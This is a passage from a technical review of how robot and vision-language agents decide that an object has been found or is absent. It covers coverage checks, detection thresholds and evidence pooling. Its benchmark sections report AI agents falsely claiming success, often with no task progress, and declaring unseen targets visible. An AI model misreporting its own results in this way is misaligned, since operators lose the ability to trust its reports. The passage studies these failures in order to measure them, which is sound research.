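In one example, the robot must answer a question about a bookshelf in the study. It finds the study but no bookshelf. It reports the task as impossible only after it has searched the whole study and found no other room that could be the study.

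Step 4 applies to reports that the object was found as well as reports that it is absent, so it can also delay a hasty claim of success. But coverage can't reveal that an object is a look-alike, so a VLM that has seen every corner of a room may still mistake a bench for a bed.

The researchers removed the coverage check and the geometric part of the exploration method, which favours nearby frontiers and those with a lot of unseen space beyond them. The table gives the navigation results.

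| Version of 3DSPMR | Tasks completed correctly | All five tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.0% | 25.0% (15 of 60 episodes) |
| Without the coverage check | 56.3% | 8.3% (5 of 60) |
| Without geometric exploration | 53.7% | 11.7% (7 of 60) |
| Without either | 47.3% | 5.0% (3 of 60) |

The largest gap, 68.0% against 47.3%, measures the effect of both parts together. The coverage check alone added about 12 percentage points and ten perfect episodes.

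These scores combine possible and impossible tasks. An agent that reported every task as impossible without moving would get 40% of them right, and five of the six rival systems scored less than that. An agent that never reported a task as impossible could score at most 60%. 3DSPMR scored 68%, so it must have recognised some impossible tasks. Its 15 perfect episodes contain 30 of the 120 impossible tasks, so it correctly identified at least a quarter of them. The true share could be far higher, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives it, or how often the robot claimed to have found a target that did not exist.

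The treatment of timeouts makes the scores harder to interpret. A robot that exceeds the step limit for a task is scored as having reported the task impossible. If the object is missing, a robot that wanders until its time runs out gets the same credit as one that searches every room and concludes that the object is absent. But the step limit for the whole episode is only twice the limit for one task, so a robot that times out on both impossible tasks fails any tasks that remain. Some of the coverage check's benefit may therefore come from ending hopeless searches early enough to leave time for other tasks, rather than from more accurate decisions.

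### What coverage leaves out

Even a true coverage of 100% does not prove that an object is absent, because a ray that crosses a grid cell shows only that the camera faced it. A mug there could have been too small to recognise, or hidden behind a kettle. If a target has a 50% chance of being in a room, and a robot covers 95% of the room and recognises 80% of the targets in the part it has seen, a fruitless search lowers that chance to 19%. Coverage of 95% therefore gives only 81% confidence that the target is absent in this example.

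Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search*, combine coverage and recall in one rule. Their system, ECROM, learns from repeated tours of a home where objects are usually kept. It gives each patch of surface, such as part of a table, a weight for how promising it is. After a look that fails to find the target, it multiplies the weight of each patch by

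1 − d · c

where d is the probability of detecting a visible target and c is the share of the patch that the camera could see. If d is 80% and the robot saw half of the patch, the weight falls to 60% of its earlier value. If it saw the whole patch, the weight falls to 20%, and if it saw none, the weight doesn't change. ECROM then rescales all the weights, which makes the unsearched patches more attractive.

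ECROM uses the rule only to decide where to look next. It assigns no weight to the object being absent from the home, so after searching everywhere without success it ranks the same places again. Adding an imaginary location to represent absence, which Chakraborty and colleagues mention in their work on search theory, would let the same calculation support a NOT-FOUND answer. That location's weight would rise after every failed look, and fastest when the robot had seen the surfaces well.

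The test of ECROM includes absent targets but combines them with the other searches in a single score. The object is not in the home in 22 of the 150 searches, and all 22 count as failures whatever the robot does, so a perfect robot could score no more than 85%. ECROM succeeded in 58.7% of all searches, or about 69% of those in which success was possible. The test also can't measure false finds, because a simulated search ends in success only when at least 500 pixels of the real target are in view.

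Koh and colleagues give their robot arm separate probabilities for a target that is absent and for one that is present but not yet seen. However, under their rule, every observed object that isn't the target is equally compatible with both possibilities, so seeing more of these objects doesn't make absence more likely relative to an unseen target. The model also has no separate event for looking everywhere and finding nothing.

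### Looking through stored images

A robot that has toured a home can search its stored images before it sets off. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tests this approach and, unlike the navigation tests above, reports separate results for a substantial number of absent targets. Its system stores each image with the position from which the robot took it. When someone asks for an object, the system returns the position of the best image or reports that the object is absent.

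Such systems usually search with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images and text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the request into an embedding and returns the image whose embedding is closest. Some image is always closest, even if the home contains nothing like the requested object, so this method can never report absence and its specificity is 0%. The researchers also used a language model to check captions of the retrieved images and reject them all if it judged the object to be missing. Specificity rose only to 8.5% or 8.7%, depending on the retrieval method, so about 91% of the requests for absent objects still produced a location.

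Their system separates retrieval from verification. It first uses image or caption embeddings to retrieve the five most promising images. SAM 3, a detector that can also report that an object isn't in an image, then checks each one. If SAM 3 finds the object in at least one image, the system returns the image with the highest score. Otherwise, it reports that the object is absent.

Paul and colleagues tested the methods on eight apartments from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, with 100 requests per apartment. About 30% of the requests were for objects that were not in the apartment. The table covers the methods that retrieve by caption and an exhaustive search that runs SAM 3 on every image. The last column contains estimates derived from the published recall, precision and specificity.

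| Method | Specificity | False finds among absent objects | Present objects found | Share of "absent" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match | 0% | 100% | 66.7% | No such answers |
| Language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 91.5% | 76.8% | Too few to estimate |
| SAM 3 checks five images | 92.5% | 7.5% | 63.8% | about 53% |
| SAM 3 checks five images, then a language model decides | 77.5% | 22.5% | 78.3% | about 65% |
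| SAM 3 checks every image | 67.6% | 32.4% | 72.5% | about 55% |

Checking every image instead of only five raised the rate of false finds about fourfold, from 7.5% to 32%. Each extra image was another chance for a false detection, as in a long search by a robot, but the rate rose much less than it would have if errors were independent. In that case, a 7.5% rate over five images would mean about 1.5% per image and 79% over 100 images, and the apartments had between 100 and 1,000 images each. One reason for the smaller increase is that errors repeat from one view of an object to the next. Another is that the five retrieved images are those most similar to the request, so they are probably the most likely to contain a look-alike.

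The most specific method failed to find 36% of the objects that were present. Its high precision implies that it seldom returned a wrong image, so nearly all of these failures must have been false NOT-FOUND answers. As a result, only about half of its NOT-FOUND answers were right, although it handled 92.5% of absent objects correctly. That proportion would be higher if more of the requests were for missing objects. The share of present objects found was 17 percentage points lower for detailed requests such as "backpack by the couch" than for short names such as "microwave". An owner could reasonably trust a find from this system but should treat its NOT-FOUND as a reason to send the robot to look.

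The researchers then took about 450 images with a small wheeled robot in a university corridor and four adjoining rooms. They made 36 requests, 15 of them for absent objects. The method that retrieved five images by caption and checked them with SAM 3 located 18 of the 21 present objects and falsely reported finding one of the 15 absent ones. Some of the published specificities for this test, including 94.1% for this method, are impossible with 15 absent objects, so the count is safer to use. On the robot's own computer, the SAM 3 check took about 2 seconds per request, compared with 3 minutes for the exhaustive search. The images came from a tour that had already ended, so an "absent" answer doesn't rule out an object in a cupboard that the robot never opened or one that someone brought in later.

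### Finds that come from expectation

The poor results of the language model that reads captions show that false finds can come from inference as well as visual resemblance. Paul and colleagues allowed the model to infer objects that a caption did not mention. If someone asked for dish soap and a caption described a kitchen sink with a bottle of cleaner, the model might infer that dish soap was there too. This helped it find objects that were present, since no caption lists everything in an image, but it could also lead the model to report dish soap in a kitchen that had none. When the model also received SAM 3's results, it could override them, and false finds were three times as common as with SAM 3 alone.

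*HEAL* describes a similar text-only test, which deletes a required object from a planner's list. GPT-4o's plans still included the deleted object in 31% of cases in one simulator and 11% in another. When the researchers replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, the rate in the first simulator rose to 61%. Telling a model which objects it had invented helped only partly. With the list replaced, this feedback reduced the rate for a small model, Llama 3 8B, from 66% to 25%.

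Some plans in that study contained no invented objects but were still wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a home that had none, a model planned to turn on the shower. A check for invented objects would pass this plan because every object in it exists. Similarly, a detector can correctly confirm that a robot has reached a real piece of furniture, even if it is not the piece the owner wanted.

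## Comparing the agent's final report with what happened

Suppose three robots search for a kettle. The first never gets near it. The second reaches it but keeps wandering until time runs out. The third stops in an empty hallway and reports that it has found the kettle. All three score zero, although the first needs to explore better, the second to recognise when it has finished, and the third to be more careful about reporting success.

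An audit can sometimes identify the second kind of failure from the robot's route, as Liu and colleagues did, but the third kind is harder to identify. In ObjectNav, an agent that has given up and an agent that mistakes a sofa for a bed can both only use the stop action, so their logs look the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to let the agent report failure as well as success, then compare the report with the simulator's hidden record of what happened.

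### Separate scores for the task and the report

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind called VIGIL, with 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. At each step the agent receives one colour image, with no depth, map or position, and its only memory is a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. The simulator does not tell it whether an action worked. The agent can move, tilt the camera, click on an object in the image to operate it, or report. A report ends the episode and contains a brief justification and one of eight statuses: success, fail, on, off, open, closed, unsafe or invalid.

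There are eight kinds of task, with 125 episodes of each.

| Task | Step limit | What the agent must do before it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel grounding | 5 | Click on a named object that is in view |
| State verification | 5 | Look at an object and determine whether it is on or off, open or closed |
| Distance approach | 12 | Move to within 1.5 m of an object that is in view |
| View search | 20 | Bring into view an object that is out of view at the start |
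| Approach and interact | 25 | Go to a visible object and operate it or pick it up |
| Sequential manipulation | 30 | Carry out a chain of steps, such as opening a container and taking something out |
| Search and interact | 35 | Find an object that is out of view, then operate it or pick it up |
| Constraint resolving | 40 | Deal with an obstacle before operating the object |

World-state completion, or W, is the share of episodes in which the task's condition holds at the end, whatever the agent reports. Benchmark success, or B, also requires a matching report. For most tasks the report must be "success", and for state verification it must be the object's actual state. An agent that opens the fridge and then runs out of steps counts toward W but not B. An agent that fails to open it and reports "fail" counts toward neither, although its report is true.

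In one state-verification episode, the agent had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. The microwave was closed and in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported "closed", and Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported "open". Claude Sonnet 4 turned away to look for a microwave, moved forward, and reported that a blue one on a counter was closed. "Closed" was the correct answer, but the report earned no credit because the target was no longer in view.

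### Silence and false claims

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and analysed the reports of ten in detail. The table covers six of those ten. The last three columns are calculated from their published counts. The share of all success claims includes no correct reports from state verification, where the right answer is never "success".

| Model | Completed (W) | Completed and correctly reported (B) | False claims of success | False claims as a share of unfinished episodes | False claims as a share of all success claims | Completed episodes with no report |
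|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 225 | 53% | 33% | 1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 353 | 59% | 57% | 4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 49 | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 153 | 25% | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 302 | 43% | 66% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 650 | 87% | 81% | 6% |

Doubao and InternVL completed almost the same share of tasks, but InternVL's benchmark success is 19.7 percentage points lower because it made no report in half of the episodes it had completed. In most of those episodes, it kept navigating. Doubao nearly always reported, but it also made seven times as many false claims of success as InternVL. A robot owner who cared mainly about false claims might prefer InternVL despite its lower score.

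Benchmark success therefore has the same weakness as the success rate in ObjectNav, because a false claim scores no worse than no claim. Chen and colleagues calculated that if InternVL had ended every episode by reporting "success", its benchmark success would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, but it would have made a false report in each of its 601 unfinished episodes.

The models rarely admitted failure, although they could have done so instead of falsely claiming success. Subtracting correct and false claims of success from all reports leaves about 6 true reports of failure among Gemini's 423 unfinished episodes and about 13 among Claude's 748. GPT-5.4 did better, with about 108 in 708. All these models are at least several months old, and stronger ones have replaced them.

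In 65% to 88% of the false success claims, depending on the model, the agent had made zero task progress, meaning it had not advanced any part of the task. For example, it had moved no closer to the target and had changed no relevant object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the situation or may use "success" as a routine way to end an episode, but they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

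The only condition in view search is that the target comes into view, so an agent that searched three rooms and then mistook a basket for a stool would probably still have zero progress by this measure. The result shows that most false claims were not near misses, but it does not show that the agents had made no effort.

### The search tasks on their own

Two of the eight tasks resemble parts of ObjectNav. View search covers finding the object, and distance approach covers walking up to it.

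| Model | View search: completed | View search: also correctly reported | Distance approach: completed | Distance approach: also correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% | 71.2% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 44.8% | 41.6% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.4% | 36.8% | 57.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.6% | 48.8% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
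| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.6% | 64.8% | 17.6% | 16.8% |

Four of the six models reported nearly every target they had brought into view. InternVL and Qwen lost much more in distance approach than in view search, perhaps because the agent has to judge a distance of 1.5 m from a single colour image.

Chen and colleagues do not report false claims by task, but their totals give a minimum for Claude Sonnet 4. It failed 146 of the 250 episodes in these two families. Across the whole test, 98 of its failed episodes ended without a false claim of success. Even if all 98 were in these two families, it falsely claimed success in at least 48 of the 146, or about a third. If it made false claims at the same rate here as elsewhere, the number was closer to 127.

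View search is also more lenient than ObjectNav and misses some errors that an ObjectNav audit would count as false stops. Once the target has been in view, the task counts as completed for the rest of the episode. An agent could pass the vase, walk on, and report success in front of a jug, and the report would count as correct. LightNav-0 would probably have received full credit for the search in which it turned away from the vase and stopped 7.4 m from it.

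### How the interface shapes the reports

The list of permitted statuses affected the results. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, had the object in view at the end of 94.4% of state-verification episodes but scored zero on its reports because it answered only "success" or "fail".

GPT-5.4 seems to have had the reverse problem. It made 540 false reports, of which only 302 claimed success. The scoring rules imply that at least 160 of the others named a state, such as "open", in an unfinished task where only "success" or "fail" made sense. If the model reported "open" for a fridge it had failed to open, that amounted to a false success declaration. Counting all such reports would raise its rate from 43% to as much as 70% of unfinished episodes. Some may have been accurate, though, such as "off" for a lamp it had failed to turn on.

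The prompt mattered less, at least for overall scores. Agents made false claims even though the prompt included a warning not to report success "from visual plausibility alone". Chen and colleagues removed this warning and a similar one for 20 configurations of open-weight models. Completion changed by at most 3.5 points and benchmark success by at most 4.8. Scores on individual tasks changed more. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B's score on state verification fell from 47.2% to 20.0%. They did not repeat the test with the closed models, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4.

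Information about failed actions had a larger effect on some models. In another experiment, the simulator reported when an object was too far away to operate and when something blocked the agent's path. Physical robots often have such signals. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average episode grew from 6.8 to 10.8 steps. But its task completion rate rose by only 2.7 points, and the share of episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points.

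### Acceptance and success in an object-search system

*F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, 2026) applies the same distinction to a complete search system. A detector proposes candidates, the robot approaches one, and a VLM, GPT-4.1 mini, accepts or rejects it. The episode ends if the VLM accepts the object. Otherwise the search continues until the step budget runs out. A person then judges whether the accepted object is the right one, and the episode succeeds only if it is and the object is also in view and within 1 m of the camera.

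The system succeeded in 42 of 75 episodes: 21 of 25 in AI2-THOR, 10 of 25 in RoboTHOR and 11 of 25 in ProcTHOR, three collections of simulated interiors. The target was present in every episode. Mirghasemi and Taheri do not divide the 33 failures into wrong acceptances and exhausted budgets, so the rate of false success declarations is unknown. They describe two failures that ended when the budget ran out, so at most 31 of 73 acceptances (42%) were wrong, and possibly none were. For AI2-THOR alone, the limit is 3 of 24. The total number of acceptances would give the exact rate, since every acceptance beyond the 42 successes was wrong.

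They do report that 84% to 90% of the verifier's decisions were correct, depending on the collection. These percentages are per candidate, not per episode, and they combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they don't show how many episodes ended in a false success declaration. In one search for a laptop, the verifier rejected the first candidate and accepted a later one, which makes two decisions in one successful episode. In a search for a remote control, it rejected several candidates and the robot ran out of steps after about 1,000 operations.

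### Correct answers from agents that never arrived

A true report doesn't prove that the agent searched properly either. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent an agent to find an object in each of 200 episodes, then asked it multiple-choice questions about things along a reference route to that object, such as whether the robot had seen a sink before or after a houseplant. The agent, which used the small VLM Qwen3-VL-4B, reached none of the 200 targets but still answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 33.0% expected from guessing.

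The same model scored 45.4% when given only the question, the choices and the name of the target's room, with no images. With images from a replay of the reference route, it scored 57.4%. The agent's own exploration had therefore added almost nothing to what the model could guess without images. In a pilot episode, the agent had not moved from its starting point when it correctly answered that no toilet was visible in the kitchen. An agent could also correctly report NOT-FOUND without searching, which is why VLN-NF also scores coverage.

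The replay result overstates the value of looking at images, because Garg and colleagues chose the images to suit each question. When asking how many rooms the robot had entered, they supplied a number of images equal to the right answer in 69 of 116 cases.

Their logs also contain false success declarations. The prompt told the agent to end the search only when it could see the target. In 172 episodes, the program stopped the agent first because it had stayed in the same position for eight steps, even if it was turning to look around. The other 28 ended with the target out of view, and in at least 10 of these the agent declared the target visible on its first action, when it could not see the target from its starting point. A few of these declarations may have referred to another object of the same kind, which the prompt allowed but the scoring did not.

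A second agent, built on a model called MomaGraph-R1, ended the search itself in 32 episodes without reaching the target in any of them. The next prompt nevertheless stated that the model had navigated to the target's room and was looking at the target, which made the agent's false declaration a premise for its later answers.

### The same comparison in manipulation

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test on newer models with a simulated two-armed robot. The model writes programs to carry out 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks, and can end an attempt by claiming success or failure. A hidden program then checks the result. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34.2%) with the researchers' own control software and in 11 of 41 (26.8%) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

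These rates also depend on the budget. Many failed attempts reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the model made any claim. This happened in 3 attempts for Astra, 11 for Opus with the researchers' software and 18 for Opus with Claude Code. Among failed attempts that did end with a claim, the claim was false in 3 of 17 for Astra, 13 of 27 for Opus with the researchers' software and 11 of 23 for Opus with Claude Code. Both Opus rates are 48%, so Opus judged its failures no better with Claude Code, but it ran out of budget more often before it could make a false claim.

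## Thresholds and the pooling of repeated detections

Raising the detection threshold is the simplest way to make a modular system declare success less readily. Fewer look-alikes then score high enough to end the search, but fewer real targets do too. A target that scores too low in one image may score higher in the next, so a strict threshold often delays a find instead of preventing it. The longer search also gives false alarms more time to accumulate.

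*Hierarchical Object-Oriented POMDP Planning for Object Rearrangement* (2024) describes the risks of raising or lowering the threshold for a tidying robot that acts once it is 70% sure where an object is. The robot's detector succeeds only 50–60% of the time. With a higher threshold, many objects would never qualify even after several direct looks, and the robot would keep searching. With a lower one, it would more often reach for objects that aren't there. The robot treats a failed grasp as proof that the object is not at that spot and never tries there again, so one mistake can rule out a location.

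### Which detections a stricter threshold removes

Wu and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold is a poor way to reject look-alikes. A sofa that the detector takes for a bed often gets a high score and a neat bounding box, while a real bed that is far away or half hidden may score low. Raising the threshold would therefore remove real beds before it removed sofas.

To illustrate what the argument would imply, suppose that over many searches for a bed, a detector flags 100 real beds, 40 sofas, and 60 brief errors caused by shadows or blur. These figures are invented.

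| Threshold | Beds accepted | Sofas accepted | Brief errors accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 36 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 28 | 0 | 59% |

The first increase is worthwhile because it removes 54 errors and loses 20 beds. The second removes 18 errors but loses 40 beds, and an accepted candidate becomes less likely to be a bed.

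Wu and colleagues assert this in their introduction but do not test it by varying the detector's threshold. They found that the detector alone accepted most of the sofas it mistook for beds, but this doesn't show how many of those sofas would pass a stricter threshold, or how many real beds would fail it.

*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) offers some indirect support. As clutter increasingly hid the target from a robot's fixed camera, the share of scenes with the target properly visible fell from all to one in eight. The average confidence of the detector, Grounding DINO, stayed near 0.40 because of false positives. In the most cluttered scenes where the target was not properly visible, the detector's confidence still exceeded its threshold 91% of the time. A robot that took a second look only when the score was low would seldom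 look again. However, these scenes were for a robot arm and had more clutter than a robot's camera usually sees while moving through a house.

*OVSegDT* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It varies the threshold of the YOLOE detector for the ten most frequent goal categories in each HM3D-OVON test set. The best threshold was between 0.1 and 0.3 for most categories. Plants and armchairs needed a low threshold, but mirrors and kitchen counters needed a high one to distinguish them from other objects. For those two, a stricter threshold evidently removed more errors than targets, so Wu and colleagues' claim can't hold for every category. The analysis reports only success, which doesn't separate false stops from missed targets, and some of the differences between categories may be chance.

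Wu and colleagues do report several kinds of error separately, but for a verifier's threshold rather than a detector's. They trained a VLM to answer yes or no about a candidate, then let it defer (postpone its decision) whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. They also trained the same VLM on the same images with "uncertain" as a third answer. They counted a view as unclear if the candidate was too small in the image, too far away, cut off or partly hidden. The table gives their results for 5,184 detections in unfamiliar HM3D homes.

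| Verifier | Clear targets accepted | Clear look-alikes rejected | Unclear targets deferred | Unclear look-alikes deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes or no, with a threshold | 79.8% | 69.4% | 82.1% | 80.6% |
| Yes, no or uncertain | 85.9% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 77.3% |

The threshold made the verifier defer on most of the unclear views, but it also reduced correct decisions on clear views by 8 to 9 percentage points. The model trained to answer "uncertain" lost less than 2 points on clear views and deferred on almost as many unclear ones.

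### A threshold set in one place and used in another

A threshold that suits one set of homes may be wrong for another. ROAM answers FOUND after a single detection above a fixed score, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that its performance is sensitive to this threshold and may decline in environments unlike those the detector was trained on. The threshold affects both of ROAM's errors, because ROAM answers NOT-FOUND when no detection passes it. If scores run lower in a new home, the robot will report present objects as missing, and if they run higher, it will report finding objects that aren't there.

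Wu and colleagues measured the effect for their verifier. They chose the deferral threshold on HM3D scenes and kept it fixed for candidates from MP3D buildings and for rendered images of difficult look-alikes. They compared it with CLOSER, their full system, which uses the "uncertain" label. The rates are per candidate, not per episode.

| Candidates | False stops, fixed threshold | False stops, CLOSER | False rejects, fixed threshold | False rejects, CLOSER | Unclear views deferred, fixed threshold | Unclear views deferred, CLOSER |
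|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, unfamiliar homes | 12.6% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 8.4% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| MP3D | 17.9% | 8.6% | 15.8% | 9.3% | 63.7% | 82.1% |
| Rendered hard cases | 23.4% | 9.8% | 20.7% | 10.9% | 46.8% | 79.2% |

False stops and false rejects both nearly doubled under the fixed threshold. The model had become confident about views too poor to support any decision, so more of them passed the threshold, both for stopping and for rejecting. A stricter detection threshold would have reduced false stops but increased false rejects. Resetting the threshold for the new homes would require labelled examples from them.

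The comparison with CLOSER is more uneven than it appears. CLOSER combines up to four views of a candidate. When it used only the latest view, its false-stop rate on HM3D was 11.4%, close to the thresholded model's 12.6%, so most of its advantage in familiar conditions came from the extra views. Wu and colleagues do not give single-view rates for the other two rows. Both models also trained on images of rendered look-alikes, but only CLOSER learned from them when to defer. The test is therefore better evidence that fixed thresholds transfer poorly to new conditions than that the extra label alone solves the problem.

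Thresholds tuned on a benchmark have a milder form of the same problem. In *Semantic Evidence Regulation via Relational Bias for Zero-Shot Object Navigation*, An, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how much evidence their system, SER-Nav, needs before it heads for a candidate. It did best on HM3D v2 with a threshold of 0.45, and they adopted that value for their main results on the same benchmark. The 74.5% success rate there may therefore be slightly inflated.

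### Requiring several detections

A system can pool evidence from several images instead of requiring a higher score from one. *Stubborn* (2022), an early example, attributes the high false-detection rate of previous systems to their reliance on a single frame for each decision. Its agent adds up the confidence scores for each place on the map. Once within 1 m of a candidate, it uses this sum and other features of the sequence to decide whether the detection was false. If so, it marks the place to avoid repeating the error there.

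Other systems count detections. In *RPT* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a robot exploring an unknown building stops if more than 60% of detections within a sliding 2-second window have a confidence above 0.6. The researchers warn that a low threshold or a short window can end the search at a false detection, while a high threshold or a long window may keep the robot from ever stopping. *SOR-Nav* (2026) requires three supporting observations and tolerates up to five misses in a row, so that the robot doesn't discard a good candidate when something briefly blocks its view.

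Suppose a window holds ten images and at least seven must contain a confident detection. If errors are independent and occur in 10% of images, a window passes by mistake about once in 110,000 times. A real target that the detector recognises in 80% of images passes 88% of the time, but one that it recognises in only half of them passes just 17% of the time. A sofa that the detector takes for a bed in 80% of images also passes 88% of the time. The window therefore removes nearly all flickering errors but does not help with a consistent look-alike. Two seconds is also too short for most robots to get a substantially different view.

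### How ApexNav combines views

Zhang and colleagues designed ApexNav to remember evidence for the target and for things that resemble it. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, a language model lists objects that a detector could mistake for the target. It also sets the confidence threshold, because small objects tend to score low.
2. The detector looks for everything on the list. The depth camera turns each detection into a set of points in space, and ApexNav adds them to any object already mapped at that place.
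3. For each possible label, the object keeps a confidence c and a count n of the points seen so far. A new detection with confidence d and v points changes the confidence to (n·c + v·d) / (n + v), an average that gives more weight to views in which more of the object is visible.
4. If a mapped object is in view but the detector doesn't report it, ApexNav enters a detection with a confidence of zero. The weight is the number of stored points that the camera can see.
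5. The label with the highest c × n wins. If it is the target's and c is above the threshold, the robot heads for the object and keeps updating. Otherwise it goes on exploring.

Suppose the robot is looking for a bed, the threshold is 0.5, and the first detection badly misidentifies a distant couch. The product of c and n, shown here for each label, is the sum of confidence times points over all views.

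| View | Detector's output | Points seen | Total for "bed" | Total for "couch" | Robot's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from far away | Bed, 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0 | Heads for the object |
| 2, closer | Couch, 0.6 | 200 | 90 | 120 | Resumes its search |
| 3, closer still | Couch, 0.7 | 300 | 90 | 330 | Keeps searching |

The false detection had the highest score of the three, but the later views showed more of the object and outweighed it. A system that kept only the highest score for each object would still label this one a bed.

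A missed detection can lower the confidence for a label, but it can't make another label win. If the detector had reported nothing in the second view, with all 100 points visible, the confidence for "bed" would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.45. That is below the threshold, so the robot would have given up the candidate. But the total for "bed" would have stayed at 90, because a miss adds zero.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of this method one at a time. The table gives success rates.

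| Version of ApexNav | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.6% | 76.2% | 39.2% |
| Without the list of similar objects | 57.0% | 75.0% | 28.7% |
| Without the penalty for misses | 50.5% | 70.2% | 35.6% |
| Keeps the highest confidence instead of averaging | 51.4% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| Each new detection replaces the old one | 44.5% | 55.0% | 27.8% |

Pooling raised success by 11 to 21 percentage points over using only the latest detection. The list of similar objects made little difference on HM3D v2 but raised success by more than 10 points on MP3D, which has more goal categories and so more chances of confusion. These are large effects for a change that needs no new detector. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false stops and how much from fewer lost targets. Even the full method made false stops in over 11% of episodes.

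### Evidence for and against a candidate

In SER-Nav, An and colleagues give every object category one of three roles. In a search for a sofa, "sofa" and its synonyms are the target, a television or coffee table is a sign that a sofa may be near, and a chair is a look-alike. Each mapped object can carry several labels. They score each label by multiplying its accumulated support across views by the reliability of its confidence scores, and the highest-scoring label determines the object's role. The robot commits to an object if "sofa" scores highest and has a strength of at least 0.45.

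Evidence against a candidate therefore affects the decision to stop only by helping another label win. It also affects exploration, because the robot gives lower priority to unexplored areas near look-alikes and near places it has visited without finding a reliable candidate. When An and colleagues removed the competition between labels, success on HM3D v2 fell from 74.5% to 66.7%. Without the penalty for areas near look-alikes, it fell to 69.8%. Removing the positive clues caused the largest drop, to 65.4%. Those clues mainly guide the search, so the system's overall gain does not measure how much stopping improved.

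Liu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *AECNav*, object to averaging because an average can never exceed the highest single score. A bed that scores 0.45 in ten views still has a confidence of 0.45 and never passes a threshold of 0.5, even though ten moderate detections in agreement should be more convincing than one. Their system adds evidence instead. It stores each candidate's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the candidate is the target. The value starts at 0, an even chance, and changes with each view:

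- If the target's score s beats the best look-alike's by at least 0.10, the value rises by up to 0.7 × ln(s / (1 − s)), after a rescaling of s.
- If the look-alike wins by that margin, the value falls by the corresponding amount.
- If the two are closer than that, it doesn't change.
- If the candidate has a positive value and should be in view but the detector misses it, the value falls by up to 0.4.

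The robot stops only if the value exceeds 1 (a probability of 73%) in at least two of five consecutive frames and the candidate is within 0.5 m. With a rescaled score of 0.75, one full-weight detection adds 0.77 and two add 1.54, so agreement between views can take a candidate past the threshold. A single detection at 0.9 also adds 1.54, but if the next view favours a look-alike at 0.75, the value drops to 0.77 and the robot can't stop at that candidate.

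On HM3D v2, AECNav succeeded in 71.9% of episodes when it went to the first detected target, 81.9% when it added up evidence for the target only, and 84.7% when it also used the two kinds of negative evidence. Adding up evidence for the target therefore accounts for 10 of the 12.8 points gained. The remaining 2.8 points are a small difference for a test of 1,000 episodes, and some of it could be chance.

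### The same mistake from every viewpoint

Pooling works when errors differ from view to view. If a sofa looks like a bed from every angle, the detector repeats its mistake in each new image, and summing the scores makes the robot more confident in that mistake. With a score of 0.8 in every view, ApexNav's average stays at 0.8, but AECNav's sum passes 1 after two views and after five reaches the system's upper limit of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%.

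The probabilistic filter that Lyu and colleagues use when the robot already has a map of the building has the same weakness. It assumes that the sensor reports the target 80% of the time when it is present and 40% of the time when it is absent. Each positive reading therefore doubles the odds that the target is there, and each negative one cuts them to a third. The robot confirms a location at 98% and rules it out at 2%. Starting from even odds, it needs six positive readings in a row to confirm and four negative ones to reject. If the assumptions hold, it will wrongly confirm an empty location at most about 2% of the time. But if the location contains a look-alike that triggers the sensor 80% of the time, the readings are indistinguishable from those of a real target, and the robot will confirm the location about 98% of the time.

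Velez and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by discounting views from nearby positions. Neither ApexNav nor AECNav does this. AECNav gives a detection more weight the more its points overlap with those already stored, which presumably favours repeated views over a first look at the other side of an object. Wu and colleagues found that their verifier's false-stop rate per candidate depended on the views it used. The rate was 11.4% with the latest view, 9.2% with the latest four, and 7.5% with four views chosen to look different from one another. Even varied views can't settle every case, such as the daybeds arranged as sofas that Wu and colleagues mention, which remain ambiguous at close range.

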